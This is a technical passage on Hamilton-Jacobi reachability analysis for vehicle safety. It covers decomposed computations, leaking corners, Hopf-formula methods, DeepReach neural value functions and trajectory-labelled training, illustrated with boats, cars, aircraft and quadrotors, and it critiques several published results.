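Chen and colleagues timed this on the car with a square obstacle. With 251 grid points per variable on a desktop computer, the direct calculation took about 80 minutes and the two smaller ones about 30 seconds. The plotted sets were indistinguishable. Smaller grids cause less numerical dissipation, so the recombined set is slightly more accurate. The paper gives no grid sizes or run times for either quadrotor.

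A safety claim needs the tube, and here the calculation has to include a minimum over time:

$$\max_u \min_s \max\{l_1, l_2\} \;\ge\; \max\{V_1, V_2\}$$

The two sides can differ because the groups may pass through their unsafe ranges at different times. Suppose the obstacle extends 1 metre either side of the origin in both horizontal directions, and the quadrotor is level, at the obstacle's height, at $(-4, -20)$ metres, flying at 10 m/s in each direction. It can't stop before crossing the obstacle's range in either direction. But it leaves the first range after about half a second and enters the second after about two seconds, so it misses the obstacle. The combined tubes still include this state as unsafe. The error is conservative, even over an unlimited horizon, because from any state outside the combined tube the quadrotor can avoid the obstacle forever by using one group's safe control.

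To avoid this loss, Chen and colleagues compute the recombined set for every instant and take the union. They state a theorem that the union equals the tube as long as none of the sets is empty. The theorem is false as stated. Take Mitchell's boat, which must drift through a dangerous metre of water but can always choose to be elsewhere at any one moment. Add a state variable $m$ that never changes, with $m = 0$ for a boat afloat and $m = 1$ for a boat at anchor, and let

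$$\dot x = (1 - m)(b - 2)$$

A boat at anchor in the dangerous stretch stays there, so no set is ever empty. But the union still misses a boat that starts afloat 1 metre above the weir. The published proof wrongly assumes that if one control leads into the unsafe set at some moment, every control does. In the car test, with a horizon of 0.5, the union did match the direct calculation, so experiments may not reveal the error. Combining the tubes is the sound choice for a safety claim.

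The paper's ten-variable example instead computes the states from which the quadrotor can reach a box of airspace within one second. Taking the union of the sets for each instant is sound here, because a state in any of them can certainly reach the goal. With wind in the model, the union may leave out some states that could also reach it.

### Leaking corners

The dangerous case is an unsafe set made of two walls, where $l = \min\{l_1, l_2\}$ and the groups share a control. Then

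$$\max_u \min\{l_1, l_2\} \;\le\; \min\{\max_u l_1,\; \max_u l_2\}$$

The right-hand side chooses the best control for each group separately. If those controls differ, the vehicle can't apply both, and the recombined value is too high.

A boat in a harbour shows how large the error can be. Rocks line the east and north shores, and the tide carries the boat 2 m/s east and 2 m/s north. The motor can push it at 2.5 m/s in any one direction. If we consider either shore alone, the motor can beat the tide and keep the boat safe forever, so each of the two smaller tubes contains only the rocks. But the tide's total speed is $2\sqrt2$, about 2.8 m/s, which is more than the motor can cancel. Whatever the pilot does, the sum of the boat's distances to the two shores shrinks by at least 0.46 m/s. The boat therefore hits the rocks eventually from any starting point in the harbour, and within about 43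 seconds if it starts 10 metres from each shore.

Over a short horizon, the missed states lie only near the corner where the boundaries of the two sets meet, hence the name "leaking corner". Analysing three aircraft pair by pair can fail in the same way. In *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025) define leaking corners by the gap between the recombined value function and the true one, and prove a condition that must hold wherever one occurs. They use this condition to find suspect states without extra computation, then correct the values there with a local update. An earlier method, which compared the controls that each group allows, worked only when the control was a single number, but theirs also handles several controls at once. Their model has no disturbance.

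The near-hover quadrotor model has separate limits on its two tilt commands and its thrust, so for a task such as staying inside a room, its recombined tubes have no leaking corners. This is partly an artefact of the model, which gives a horizontal acceleration of $g\tan\theta_x$ regardless of thrust. A real quadrotor accelerates sideways by tilting its thrust, so if it cuts thrust to avoid the ceiling, it also loses its horizontal braking. The real vehicle therefore has a leaking corner where the ceiling meets a wall.

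### Turning a link between groups into a disturbance

When one group of variables does depend on another, an engineer can separate them by treating the other group's variables as a disturbance. Bansal and colleagues explain that this can keep the error in a chosen direction, so for safety the computed tube contains the true one. They also cite a method that reduces the excess but takes more computation.

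The stronger the coupling between groups, the more conservative this approximation becomes. A real quadrotor loses lift when it tilts. With 10 degrees of both pitch and roll it loses about 3 percent, or at most 0.6 m/s² at full thrust, and adding a disturbance of that size to the vertical group makes the result only slightly more conservative. Thrust affects horizontal motion much more strongly, because it can fall to zero. If the horizontal groups treated thrust as a disturbance, the opponent could switch off horizontal control, and the resulting tube would be sound but nearly useless.

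Obstacles that aren't boxes also need an approximation. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, point out that using the obstacle's projection onto each group of variables always errs on the side of caution. A round pillar, for example, becomes the square around it, which covers 27 percent more ground.

Another approach keeps the ten-variable model but does not plan with it. In FaSTrack, which Bansal and colleagues describe, a fast planner draws a path using a much simpler model. A differential game, solved in advance, bounds how far the real vehicle can stray from any such path, accounting for wind and for the vehicle dynamics that the path ignores. If the planner keeps at least this distance from obstacles, the vehicle will not hit them. The demonstration used a ten-variable quadrotor following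 a path in three dimensions.

### Solving for the value at one state

A grid program computes the value everywhere, although a quadrotor in flight needs it only at its present state. In the 1960s Eberhard Hopf found a formula that gives the value at a single point for some equations of this type. Darbon and Osher (2016), in *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, turned it into a numerical method without a grid. In the notation used here, with $\tau$ the time left, the formula for the set at one instant is

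$$V(x,\tau) = \max_p \big\{\, p\cdot x - l^*(p) + \tau H(p) \,\big\}, \qquad l^*(p) = \max_y \{\, p\cdot y - l(y) \,\}$$

The vector $p$ has one entry per state variable. Where $V$ has a gradient, the best $p$ is that gradient, so the search also yields the safe control. The formula requires $l$ to be convex, which makes the unsafe set convex too. It also requires $H$ to be continuous and to depend only on the slopes, so the dynamics cannot depend on the state.

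Mitchell's boat meets both conditions. Its unsafe stretch from −1 to 0 is where $l = |x + \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$ is zero or negative, and its Hamiltonian is $H = |p| - 2p$. Then $l^*(p) = (1-p)/2$ for $p$ between −1 and 1 and is infinite otherwise, so the search covers only that range. The expression peaks at one of the two ends, which gives

$$V = |x + \tfrac12 - 2\tau| + \tau - \tfrac12$$

This is zero or negative exactly when $x$ lies between $3\tau - 1$ and $\tau$, as found earlier by direct reasoning.

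The boat also shows how the search can go wrong. For a boat 2 metres above the weir with one second left, the peak at $p = 1$ has height 1 and the one at $p = -1$ has height 0. An optimiser that stops at the lower peak declares a safe boat unsafe. This error is always cautious, because $V$ is the maximum over all $p$, so no single $p$ can give a higher value. According to Bansal and colleagues, the developers of the version for linear systems suggest starting the search from several points to make this error less likely.

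If the vehicle has to stay inside a region, as in the harbour, $l$ is concave and the formula becomes a minimum. For a boat at distances $a$ and $b$ from the two shores, it reads

$$V = \min_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big\{ \lambda a + (1-\lambda)b - 2\tau + 2.5\,\tau\sqrt{\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2} \Big\}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the value for each shore alone. With both distances at 10 metres, each value is $10 + 0.5\tau$, so the state looks safe forever. The minimum, at $\lambda = \tfrac12$, is about $10 - 0.23\tau$ and reaches zero after 43 seconds. The formula therefore fixes the leaking corner problem, but only if the search for the minimum finishes. An unfinished search gives a value that is too high, which can make an unsafe state look safe.

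The formula can also produce the tube for the boat. Mitchell and colleagues obtained the tube from an equation with $\min\{0, H\}$ in place of $H$, and for this boat that expression still depends only on the slope. Putting it into the formula gives the correct tube, from −1 to $\tau$.

Linear systems, $\dot x = Ax + Bu + Ew$, need a change of variables because their motion depends on the state. Let $y = e^{A\tau}x$, the state the system would reach after the remaining time $\tau$ with no control or disturbance. Only the control and disturbance change $y$, so the Hamiltonian no longer depends on the state. It does vary with time, so an integral over the remaining time replaces $\tau H(p)$. For a convex unsafe set, the result is the value the control could guarantee if the disturbance knew the control's entire schedule in advance. This can be lower than the true value but never higher, so the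 method is still sound. Wetzlinger and Althoff's formula describes the set of states with zero or negative value geometrically.

However, this covers only one instant. The method for the boat's tube doesn't carry over, because the change of variables can't remove the state from $\min\{0, H\}$. Taking the union over many instants isn't sound either.

*Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017) applies the formula to pursuit and evasion in many dimensions but leaves nonlinear systems to future work. Yat Tin Chow and co-authors addressed Hamiltonians that depend on the state in *Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for State-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017).

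### A linear model with an extra opponent

The quadrotor's equations are nonlinear only in the term $g\tan\theta_x$. For small tilts this is close to $g\theta_x$, and up to 10 degrees the two differ by at most 0.018 m/s². We can therefore use the linear model and give the opponent an extra push $e$ of up to that size:

$$\dot v_x = g\theta_x + e, \qquad |e| \le 0.018$$

The opponent can now produce the true motion, among others, so any state from which the control can guarantee safety against this stronger opponent is also safe in the original model. The linear version of Hopf's formula also applies.

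The added caution depends on the horizon and the range of tilts. A steady push of 0.018 m/s² moves the quadrotor 9 millimetres in one second and about 90 centimetres in ten. If the tilt can reach 30 degrees, the bound grows to 0.53 m/s², about a tenth of the horizontal acceleration available at that angle. The bound also has to hold at every state the quadrotor might visit, so the proof must first show that the tilt stays within the assumed range. A forward enclosure can do this, but a loose one requires a larger bound.

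Sharpless, Herbert and co-workers published work on such games in 2024 under the name "antagonistic error", adding extra state variables to the linear game. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) cites this work and the group's earlier combination of Hopf's formula and Koopman operators. A Koopman method looks for functions of the state that evolve linearly. For example, the system $\dot x_1 = -x_1$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + x_1^2$ becomes linear if we add the variable $x_3 = x_1^2$, since $\dot x_3 = -2x_3$.

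With a control in the first equation, $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + u$, the third becomes $\dot x_3 = -2x_3 + 2x_1u$, which is no longer linear because the state multiplies the control. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) develops the approach for nonlinear systems with an opponent. In general, the enlarged linear model is only approximate. A safety claim needs a proven bound on the model's error, which can then be treated as an extra input that the opponent controls. Without that bound, the computed value is only an estimate, so a positive value does not guarantee safety.

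## Three vehicles in nine dimensions: DeepReach

Neither shortcut works for three aircraft that must avoid one another. If we split the problem into pairs of aircraft, the recombined tubes can miss unsafe states because the pairs share controls. Turning makes the motion too nonlinear for Hopf's formula. With a position and a heading for each aircraft, the joint state has nine variables, too many for a grid with 101 points per variable. In 2020 Bansal and Tomlin proposed DeepReach, which stores the value function in a neural network instead of a table.

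The network takes a state and a time as inputs and returns one number, $V_\theta(x,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. It has three layers of 512 units and fewer than a million weights. An extra state variable adds 512 weights to the network but multiplies the size of the grid by 101.

### Training on the equation itself

Engineers usually train a network on examples with known answers, but nobody has the answers in nine dimensions. Bansal and Tomlin train on the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality instead. Their loss, the number that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

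$$h_1 = |V_\theta(x,T) - l(x)|, \qquad h_2 = \big|\min\{D_tV_\theta + H,\; l - V_\theta\}\big|$$

The first part of the loss, $h_1$, measures how far the network is from the end condition, and it applies only to samples at the final time. The second, $h_2$, is the residual, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at the sampled state and time. The total loss is $h_1 + \lambda h_2$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without $h_1$, a constant function could have zero loss.

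Automatic differentiation computes the slopes in the residual exactly from the network's formula. Each training iteration draws 65,000 states at random, evaluates the loss there and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The same slopes later determine the safe control, as they do in grid-based methods.

The braking car shows what a residual measures. Its converged value is $p - v^2/8$. Suppose a network produced $p - cv^2$ with some other constant $c$. For a car moving towards the wall, the Hamiltonian is then $v(8c - 1)$, and at 20 m/s this is the smaller of the two terms for each $c$ below:

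| $c$ | Edge of the tube at 20 m/s | Residual before taking its size | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 m | −4 | false safe |
| 0.125 | 50 m | 0 | none |
| 0.15 | 60 m | 4 | false unsafe |

Because $h_2$ does not depend on the sign, the rule that lets the car hit the wall gets the same loss as the rule that brakes ten metres early. *ConDR* (2026) identifies this symmetry as the reason DeepReach can classify unsafe states as safe.

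### Why the activations are sines

Between its layers, a network applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to each unit. The most common activation, the ReLU, makes the network piecewise linear, so its slope is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. A ReLU network is therefore poorly suited to a loss that depends on slopes.

Suppose a piecewise linear function with pieces 1 m/s wide approximates the braking car's value. It is off by at most 3 centimetres, but the error in its slope produces residuals of up to 0.5. Halving the width of the pieces cuts the error in the value to a quarter but only halves the residual. Training also has trouble moving the creases to better places, because a small shift of a crease changes the slope only at the samples it crosses.

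The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so a network with sine activations has smooth derivatives of the same kind as its values. Vincent Sitzmann and co-authors had shown in 2020 that such networks represent a signal's derivatives well. Bansal and Tomlin repeated the two-aircraft test with ReLU and two other common activations, using five random starting points for each. The mean squared errors were about ten times as large as with sines.

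However, sine networks are harder to optimise than ReLU networks, as Wang and Wu (2023) point out in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*. They tried mixing the two kinds of layer. On the two-aircraft game, more sine layers generally gave a more accurate tube but took longer to train.

### Starting from the end

The equation determines how $V$ changes over time, but only the end condition fixes its level, so an error near the final time carries over to all earlier times. Training therefore starts with 10,000 iterations on the end condition alone, with $\lambda$ set to zero. Over the next 100,000 iterations, the range of sampled times grows steadily backward from $T$ until it covers the whole horizon. This schedule, called curriculum training, follows the same order as a grid program, which also starts from $l$ and works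 backward.

### Two aircraft against a known answer

The first test was the two-aircraft game, with speeds of 0.75 m/s, turn rates of up to 3 radians per second and a collision radius of 0.25 metres. The tightest turn has the same radius as the collision zone, as in Mitchell's version, so the two games differ only in scale. One second here corresponds to 3 of Mitchell's time units.

After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, DeepReach had a mean squared error of $1.9\times10^{-4}$ against the analytic solution. The square root is 0.014, so a typical error was about 1.4 centimetres if the unit is metres. The volume error was 0.43 percent. Bansal and Tomlin's definition of this figure counts both unsafe states marked safe and safe states marked unsafe, although they introduce it as only the first kind. The share of errors that were unsafe states marked safe is therefore unknown.

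For three variables, the grid is still the better tool because it is fast and very accurate. But the test shows that a network can recover a tube with creases from the equation alone. Anyone repeating the test should use the Hamiltonian derived earlier for the two aircraft, because the formula printed in the DeepReach paper has a minus sign in front of the evader's turning term. That sign would make the evader steer towards the pursuer.

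Training covers a one-second horizon, so the result is a finite-horizon tube. A state outside it is safe for one second but, as the braking car showed, may still be bound to crash later. For two aircraft, one second may well be long enough for the tube to stop growing, since the network closely matched Merz's solution, which has no time limit. But Bansal and Tomlin report no convergence test, and their larger problems have no analytic solution to compare against. None of these runs therefore establishes a safe set that holds for every horizon.

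They then posed the same game with all six variables, three for each aircraft. Training took 17 hours, and the mean squared error, after conversion back to relative coordinates, was $2.1\times10^{-4}$. The accuracy barely changed, but the test is a favourable one because the value depends only on the relative position and heading. Although the network had seven inputs, counting time, the function it had to learn was no more complicated than before.

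### What the pairs miss

The nine-variable game has two evaders and one pursuer. The pursuer plays the disturbance and wins if any two of the three aircraft come within the collision radius, even if those two are the evaders. Earlier work usually solved the game for each pair and took the union of the three tubes. This can leave out unsafe states, because a manoeuvre that saves one evader from the pursuer may take it into the other evader.

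Three boats in a canal too narrow for overtaking make the failure easy to calculate. A pursuer that can do 2 m/s starts at 0 metres. Ahead of it are a fast boat at 30 metres, also capable of 2 m/s, and a barge at 60 metres that manages only 1 m/s. Two boats collide if they come within 10 metres of each other. Taken in pairs, the boats are safe for 45 seconds:

- The fast boat can match the pursuer's speed and keep its 30 metres.
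- The fast boat can always hang back from the barge.
- The pursuer gains 1 metre per second on the barge and needs 50 seconds to come within 10 metres of it.

After 40 seconds, however, the pursuer is 20 metres behind the barge, so the fast boat between them must be within 10 metres of at least one. A collision within 45 seconds is certain, although every pairwise tube classifies the starting state as safe.

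Bansal and Tomlin trained the nine-variable network for 20 hours. They fixed the two evaders' positions and all three headings, then plotted the pursuer positions that the network classified as unsafe. This unsafe region was larger than the union of the pairwise tubes. In a simulation from a position inside it but outside the pairwise tubes, with both sides following the network's controls, the pursuer forced the two evaders to collide with each other. From a position just outside the unsafe region, the evaders barely escaped.

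The simulations illustrate the three-way effect but don't prove where the boundary lies. Both sides use controls from the same approximate network, so a better evader might escape from inside the region and a better pursuer might force a collision from outside it. When the simulation used the pairwise value function instead, no collision occurred. Bansal and Tomlin take this as a sign that the danger comes from the three-way interaction. The result supports that reading only if the pursuer also followed the weaker pairwise strategy. If the pursuer had played its best, the evaders' escape would mean that the state was safe.

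Wang and Wu later trained their own networks on the three-aircraft problem and tested them more broadly, on 100,000 random states. They simulated each state under the network's own controls and disturbances and compared the outcome with the prediction. The predictions were wrong for 19.0 percent of states with sine activations throughout and 23.5 percent with ReLU throughout. Mixed designs ranged from 19.0 to 27.2 percent. These figures include both false safe and false unsafe predictions, and some of the apparent false unsafe ones may have occurred because the learned pursuer played badly. But the all-sine network also gave a value of 0.55, meaning safe, to a state from which the simulation ended in a collision. For comparison, the collision radius in their two-aircraft test was 0.25.

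### Two cars on a narrow road

The last example of 2020 has ten variables and combines avoiding failure with reaching a goal. A car has to pass a stranded vehicle by moving into the other lane while another car approaches in that lane. Each moving car has a position, a heading, a speed and a steering angle. The computed set contains the joint states from which both cars can reach their targets without hitting anything or leaving the road. Here a negative value marks the good states, so the dangerous error is a set that is too large. With $g$ positive on the forbidden states and the control now minimising the Hamiltonian, the equation becomes

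$$\max\big\{\min\{D_tV + H,\; l - V\},\; g - V\big\} = 0$$

Training took 25 hours. The two cars collided when they followed their planned paths. When the safe control took over at the edge of the set, the oncoming car swerved towards the kerb, the first car took a tighter line around the stranded vehicle, and both reached their targets. Bansal and Tomlin also ran a case in which the first car ignored the safe control and the oncoming car swerved harder to avoid it. The computation assumed that both cars cooperate, so even an exact solution would not guarantee safety in that case. Bansal and Tomlin give no error figure for this problem.

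Tasks of this kind have remained difficult for the method. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that the nested minimum and maximum leave almost no training signal far from the boundary, so training converges slowly and often inaccurately. It therefore supplements the equation with values from simulated trajectories.

### Building the end condition into the network

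The original loss has a weak point in $h_1$. The network only approximates the end condition, the result depends on the weight $\lambda$, and any error at the final time spreads backward. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed this term by writing the value as

$$V_\theta(x,t) = l(x) + (T - t)\,O_\theta(x,t)$$

where $O_\theta$ is the network's output. At $t = T$ the second term vanishes, so the end condition holds exactly whatever the weights are. Only the residual is left to minimise, and $\lambda$ disappears.

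For the braking car with time $\tau$ left, the network would have to learn $-v + 2\tau$ when $\tau$ is too short for the car to stop, and $-v^2/(8\tau)$ when it is long enough. At the final time, the rate of change $D_tV_\theta$ equals $-O_\theta$, so random initial weights produce random rates there. Singh and colleagues therefore begin by training the output towards zero at the final time. Zero is only a neutral starting point, since the correct output for the car there is $-v$.

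They compared the methods by the share of the state space still classified as safe, or as able to reach the goal, after a statistical correction for the network's errors. The "no time factor" column is for a network that learns the difference from $l$ without the factor $T - t$, so it doesn't satisfy the end condition exactly. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Problem | State variables | Original DeepReach | No time factor | Exact end condition |
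|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling wheel without a rim, reaching a steady gait | 2 | 44.1% | 41.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot among five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% | 35.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket reaching a landing pad | 6 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft, all cooperating | 9 | 62.3% | 55.1% | 68.6% |

The bicycle result shows that a tube can look accurate and still contain large errors. Before the correction, the original method recovered 92.4 percent of the reference volume and the new one 95.1 percent. But the correction has to cover the largest errors, and it left the original method with much less volume. Singh and colleagues suggest that the narrow gaps between obstacles caused the problem. The aircraft in the last row have no pursuer, so that row isn't evidence about the 2020 game.

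Later work has used variations of this idea. The function $l$ often has creases, and the formula above carries them into every earlier time. In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) let the weight on $l$ decay as $e^{-(T-t)}$, which is 37 percent one time unit before $T$, and found that this improved training.

### Does the cost depend on the dimension?

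Bansal and Tomlin claim that DeepReach's requirements scale with the complexity of the value function and not directly with the number of state variables. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still describes the method this way. The claim is clearly right for memory, because the designer chooses the size of the network. The reported training times also look encouraging, at 16, 17, 20 and 25 hours for three, six, nine and ten variables.

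But those times are for a fixed number of iterations, not for training to a set accuracy. The two smaller problems ran for 110,000 iterations and the two larger ones for 160,000, at about half a second per iteration in every case. An iteration therefore takes about as long in ten dimensions as in three, but the times don't show how many iterations are needed for a given accuracy. For nine and ten variables, Bansal and Tomlin had no reference solution to measure accuracy against.

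The samples also spread out as the dimension grows. Over a full training run, the three-variable problem receives about 7 billion sampled states, as many as a grid with 1,900 points per variable. The nine-variable problem receives about 10 billion, as many as a grid with only 13 points per variable. The network can fill in the values between samples if the value function is simple there, but it may miss a narrow unsafe region. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach still uses data inefficiently and struggles with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints.

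Bansal and Tomlin regard the curse of dimensionality as a fundamental limitation of any method based on dynamic programming, and they don't expect to escape it in general. But they suggest that the value functions of many common robots have a hidden low-dimensional structure. We know this structure for the six-variable game, for example.

A later experiment with 50 variables fits this explanation. Li and colleagues trained a network on 25 independent pursuit games of two variables each, in which the system fails if any one game is lost. In simulations from 2,048 random starting states, 3.6 percent of the states that the network classified as safe ended in failure, compared with 0.9 percent for five games and ten variables. Because the games share no controls or disturbances, the exact tube is the union of 25 two-variable tubes, which a grid program could compute quickly. The test still shows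 that a network can learn this structure without being given it, though its errors grow with the dimension.

### What the convergence theory promises

Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proved two theorems about a variant of DeepReach whose loss uses the largest error over all states and times instead of the average. First, networks exist that make this loss arbitrarily small. Second, if a sequence of networks drives this loss to zero, the networks converge uniformly to the true value function, which means that their largest error anywhere in the region also goes to zero. This holds for any training algorithm.

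The second theorem assumes that the training loss reaches zero, but nothing in the theory ensures that it will. Gradient descent can get stuck, and a network of fixed size may not be able to represent the solution. The theorem also gives no rate, so an engineer can't use it to determine how wrong a network with a small remaining loss may be. For a smooth network, a bound on the largest residual does limit the error in $V$, by the argument used for the function $W$ in the braking car. Finding the largest residual is harder, because training checks only samples.

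An average can hide a large residual. If the residual is 1 at one state in 100,000 and zero everywhere else, the average is 0.00001, and about half of all batches of 65,000 samples contain no state with the large residual. Those states could still lead to a crash if they lie at the edge of the tube.

The proof also assumes that the value function is smooth. Hofgard accepts that some of these equations have only viscosity solutions but says this is not a concern for the two-aircraft game. That claim is hard to reconcile with the crease in the game's value function at head-on approaches. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, also describes the surface of the tube as non-differentiable in places. In general, Mitchell and colleagues prove only that the value function is Lipschitz continuous, which limits its slope but allows creases. The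 theorem therefore doesn't cover the standard test problem.

The theorem also assumes that optimal trajectories never leave the region where it applies. Hofgard scales all states into a box to satisfy this assumption, but two aircraft can still fly apart and out of the box.

Hofgard's experiments show errors at the crease. The pretrained network from 2020 was noticeably worse for aircraft flying towards each other than at other headings. A sine network is smooth everywhere, so it has to round off the crease. The crease is the bottom of a valley, because the evader can escape more easily if the pursuer is slightly to one side. Rounding it off raises the value there, which can make the network classify unsafe states as safe.

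Training on the largest error for 1,000 more iterations took about five minutes. Afterward, the head-on slice of the tube matched the analytic solution more closely, and the largest error was smaller than after the original 16 hours of training. The largest error kept falling over 10,000 iterations, although training became slightly less stable.

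## A thirteen-dimensional quadrotor: learning the value function from simulated flights

A quadrotor model that allows flight at any angle has thirteen state variables: three for position, three for velocity, three for rotation rates and four for orientation. Unlike the near-hover model, it doesn't split into small groups of variables, because the thrust pushes the vehicle in whichever direction it leans. A grid with 101 points per variable would need about $10^{26}$ points.

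Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, computed the states from which this quadrotor can avoid a vertical pillar for one second. The pillar has a radius of 0.5 metres, the quadrotor flies at up to 5 m/s along each axis, and there is no wind. DeepReach, with the end condition built into the network, classified 71.3 percent of the state space as safe after a statistical correction for its errors. Also training the network on simulated flights raised this to 93.7 percent.

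### Why a small residual can hide a large error

The DeepReach loss measures how well the network's slopes fit the equation at sampled points, and many wrong functions fit it almost everywhere. The braking car's converged value is $p - v^2/8$. Suppose a network is correct up to 10 m/s, 5 metres too high above 11 m/s, and has a straight ramp in between. Adding a constant doesn't change any slope, so the residual is zero for every approaching car faster than 11 m/s. But at 20 m/s the network puts the edge of the tube at 45 metres instead of 50, and a car that starts braking at 45 metres hits the wall.

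The residual is nonzero only on the ramp, where it is at most 2 m/s. If the training samples cover speeds from 0 to 30 m/s evenly, one sample in thirty falls on the ramp and the average loss is about 0.03. To remove the error, training has to push the ramp up through all the higher speeds, although the samples at those speeds have zero residual. Such a ramp is easier to miss in thirteen dimensions. The quadrotor's training run draws about 8 billion samples, which is as many as a grid with fewer than six points per variable would have.

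Feng and colleagues found that this can happen even in small problems. One test has only a drone's height, vertical speed and a constant thrust setting, and the drone must avoid a floor and a ceiling 3 metres apart. DeepReach's mean squared error was 7.81, a typical error of 2.8 metres. In a test with a model racing car, the network's output stayed at $l(x)$, the car's current distance to the edge of the track, so it ignored the car's speed.

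### Labels from trial flights

The value at a state is the closest approach under the best control, so a program can estimate it by trying out controls. Feng and colleagues take their method from model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly searches for the best sequence of controls over a short horizon. For each sampled state and time, the program draws 100 control sequences at random around a nominal one. It simulates a flight under each sequence in steps of 0.02 seconds and records the smallest $l$ along the way. The best sequence becomes the new nominal one, and the program repeats this ten times. The best of these smallest values becomes the label for that state and time.

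The states along the best flight also get labels, with almost no extra computation, because the smallest $l$ from each point onward is already known. For the quadrotor, 30,000 starting states produced 230,000 labels in two and a half minutes. Apart from errors due to the time step, a label from a complete flight is never too high, because no trial can do better than the best control. It can be too low if the search is poor, which can make a safe state look unsafe.

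Training has three stages. The network first learns from the labels alone. The time curriculum then starts, and the loss becomes

$$h_2 + \lambda\,|\hat V - V_\theta|$$

where $h_2$ is DeepReach's residual, $\hat V$ is the label and the program keeps adjusting $\lambda$ so that both terms affect the weights about equally. In the last stage, the loss gives extra weight to states that the network classifies as safe and the labels as unsafe.

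Long flights are hard to search because one second has 50 steps with four controls each, or 200 numbers to choose. So each time the curriculum moves back another 0.2 seconds, the program makes new labels by searching only the first 0.2 seconds of each flight and taking the rest of the value from the network. The network's errors carry over into these labels, so they may also be too high.

The table gives the percentage of the state space that each method could still classify as safe after the correction. For the 40-variable system, it gives the percentage of the true set recovered.

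| Problem | State variables | Residual only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling (true value 26.2) | 2, plus thrust setting | 0 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Quadrotor and pillar | 13 | 71.3 | 43.0 | 93.7 |
| Model racing car | 7 | 0 | 0 | 76.1 |
| One variable driving 39 others | 40 | 38.2 | not tested | 97.1 |

Even with 15 million labels for the quadrotor, the network trained only on labels did badly because they were too sparse to interpolate between. The labels fix the level of the value function at scattered points, and the residual determines its shape between them. Without the curriculum, the combined method recovered nothing for either the quadrotor or the racing car, but dropping the first or last stage of training changed the quadrotor's result by less than one percentage point.

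The racing car needed 3.3 million labels and five hours of training, compared with 230,000 labels and three hours for the quadrotor. Feng and colleagues conclude that these requirements depend mainly on the problem's complexity, not its dimension. They also used the car's value function in a safety filter for a controller trained to imitate an expert. Without the filter, the controller left the track in all 30 simulated runs, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, the car drove for 25 seconds without a collision every time.

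### When the wind plays against the search

This method assumes there is no disturbance. With one, the program can't simply keep the best flight, because the disturbance would have responded differently to each control sequence. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025) instead makes two sets of labels. For the first, the program searches over the control while the disturbance follows the current network's slopes, always pushing the value down. For the second, it searches over the disturbance while the control follows the network.

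If both searches were perfect, the two labels would bracket the true value. The learned disturbance may be suboptimal, so the best control against it can achieve a result above the true value. The learned control may be suboptimal too, so the worst disturbance against it can push the result below the true value. Real searches are imperfect, so neither label is a reliable bound, but the two should get closer as the network improves. Unlike the earlier method, *MADR* skips the first stage, because the simulated opponents need a partly trained network.

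The disturbance on the thirteen-variable quadrotor now includes wind forces along all three axes and torques about them. Teoh and colleagues report a safe rate of 98.9 percent over 100,000 simulated flights, compared with 86.6 percent for ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a controller and an adversary together. Their method took 4.2 hours to train, compared with 1.7 for DeepReach.

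A two-vehicle pursuit game with six state variables allows a comparison with a grid solution. The true tube fills 7.51 percent of the tested region, compared with 7.82 percent for the tube found by *MADR*, 4.60 for DeepReach and 0.37 for ISAACS. Teoh and colleagues describe their result as within 0.03 percent of the truth, but the *MADR* and true figures differ by 0.31 percentage points. They also report overlap scores of 0.997, 0.969 and 0.928. All three scores are high because they appear to measure overlap between the safe sets, which fill over 92 percent of the region. ISAACS scored 0.928 even though it found at most a twentieth of the unsafe states.

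The methods then played against each other from 100 states just outside the true tube, where a perfect evader escapes. The pursuer using the grid solution caught the *MADR* evader in 17 percent of games and the DeepReach evader in 71 percent. It also caught an evader using the same grid solution in 10 percent, so the benchmark is imperfect too.

The largest game has two drones and 20 variables, and the group also flew it with real drones. If the evader can escape from nearly everywhere in such a game, the value function is almost flat and the pursuer can't use its slopes to decide where to go. Teoh and colleagues therefore train a second value function for staying close and use it whenever a catch isn't possible. In three-minute flights, the pursuer was in a catching position 26.4 percent of the time with this second function and 11.6 percent without it. Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds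 and formal guarantees to future work. *ConDR* points out that *MADR* keeps DeepReach's symmetric residual.

### Choosing where to train

Simulated trajectories can also be used to choose where to evaluate the residual. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) simulate the system from random starts under the network's current control and disturbance, add a little random noise to the motion, and train on the states the trajectories visit. They use no labels or curriculum. They also write the value as $l(x)$ minus a quantity that can't be negative, so the predicted closest approach can never be greater than the present distance.

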